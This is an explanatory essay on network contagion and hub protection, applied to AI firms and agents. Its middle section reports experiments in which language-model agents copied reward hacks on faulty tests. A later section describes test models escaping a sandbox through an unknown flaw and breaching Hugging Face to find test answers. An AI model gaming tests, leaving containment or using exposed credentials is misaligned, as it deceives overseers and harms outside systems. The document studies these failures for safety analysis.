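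Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same contrast in simulations with λ at 0.25. On networks built by Barabási and Albert's rule, with an average of six links per node, protecting the best-connected 16% of nodes eliminated the infection, while protecting nodes at random reduced it only slowly. On a map of 6,313 parts of the Internet, protecting a random quarter cut the level of infection by less than half, but protecting the best-connected nodes worked even when very few were protected. On networks where nodes had fairly similar numbers of links, about 38.5% of them needed protection, and choosing the best-connected ones gave no advantage.

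Their best-known claim, that random protection fails unless it covers everyone, is strictly true only of an infinitely large network. Their approximation implies that random protection would work at about 61% coverage in a network of 1,000 nodes and about 81% in a network of a million. On a map of 3,677 AI companies, protecting 16% would mean protecting nearly 600.

The advantage of protecting hubs also depends on hubs passing on more than other nodes do. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* examines a case in which every infected node can pass on the same amount, however many links it has. In that case, protecting the best-connected nodes slowed the infection much less. A worm that copies itself to every contact fits the original model. An attacker who must work on each new victim by hand is closer to the second, because an attacker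 with time for only three victims gains little from a hub's extra contacts.

Protecting the hubs doesn't prevent a harm that starts separately in each firm. If a small developer's medical product gives a patient dangerous advice because nobody tested it, the fault didn't come through a hub, so a protected hub can't block it. The 9.1% risk in the accident example would remain.

### Cheating that passes between AI agents

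Behaviour can also spread among AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructed them to report a faulty test and not to cheat. An agent could still pass by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

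In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the 64 honest agents stayed silent, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. On another problem no agent copied the cheat, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

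In experiments with smaller groups, Vaid controlled what each agent saw, which makes it clearer that exposure caused the cheating. Showing GPT-4.1 agents a single cheat that the system had accepted raised their cheating from 9% to 86%. Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated.

This was close to a simple contagion, since one example was often enough. Costly safety practices seem to need several examples to spread. If companies behaved like these agents, careless shortcuts would spread through the industry more easily than safety practices.

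But the experiments are weak evidence about companies. No firms or people took part, and the agents had no customers or reputation to lose and faced no legal liability. Their habit of cheating was also short-lived. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if not. Every agent in the networks had six neighbours, so the experiments couldn't test whether protecting hubs would contain the cheating.

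The results are more directly useful to a firm that runs teams of agents. A record that every agent reads works like a hub, because one bad entry can reach the whole team. Vaid suggests that a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should arrive before the system accepts a cheat. Warnings that came after a cheat had been accepted were much less effective.

### When a hub fails

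An immune hub stops an infection from spreading through its links, but when a hub fails, nothing else can travel through its links, including whatever other firms need.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási measured how removing nodes affected path lengths in networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. When they removed a random 5% of the nodes from a scale-free network, the average shortest path between the remaining nodes hardly changed, because most of the removed nodes had few links. When they removed the best-connected 5%, the average path doubled. On a map of the Internet, removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path.

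Losing hubs can also split a network apart. The scale-free network broke into small pieces after losing the best-connected 18% of its nodes, while a network with random links broke up after losing about 28%, whichever nodes they were. The map of the Internet broke up after losing only its best-connected 3%. *Network Robustness Revisited (2022)* notes that scale-free networks are famous for surviving random failures, while several caveats known to experts have received much less attention.

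For AI, however, neither path lengths nor counts of links show whether a firm can replace a supplier. Cen and colleagues warn that the AI supply chain is sensitive to the failure of its best-connected companies, because they also join groups of firms that otherwise have few ties. That is a reason to spend heavily on security and backup systems at the hubs, and for their customers to keep a second supplier.

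A fault in a hub's model can also affect every firm that uses it at once. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious model fault in a year. If each uses a different model and the faults are independent, an average of one firm is affected each year, and the chance that ten or more are affected is below one in a million. If they all use the same model, the average is still one firm a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 are affected together.

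Safety work at the shared supplier might cut that chance to 0.1%. The average would then be a tenth of what it would be with separate models, but a failure would still hit all 100 firms at once. This would be an excellent trade-off for many products. It would be a worse one for hospitals, which can send patients elsewhere if one hospital's system fails but not if they all do.

Vaid's results suggest that agents built on one model can share a weakness. When agents could see a cheat that had been accepted, nearly all the GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, while all 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents reported the faulty test. A company that ran only Luna would have the same weakness in all its agents. The models may rank differently in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

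### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies are among the 15 best-connected organisations on Cen and colleagues' map, where OpenAI has 981 links and Hugging Face has 254.

According to OpenAI (2026), it had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped the isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then went to Hugging Face to look for the test answers, and compromised parts of its systems between July 11 and 13. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an internal research model it never intended to release, and says GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

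Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to some internal data sets and credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models or data sets on its site. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day that this activity was probably connected to the intrusion. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

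These accounts come from the companies involved, although OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. They describe a failure that someone listing hubs to protect could easily miss. A safety funder would want a leading laboratory to test for dangerous abilities, but here the test itself put another hub at risk. The damage could have spread much further if the models had changed files that thousands of developers download. The models also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services outside the two hubs.

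Safeguards at other large providers then hindered the response. Hugging Face tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.
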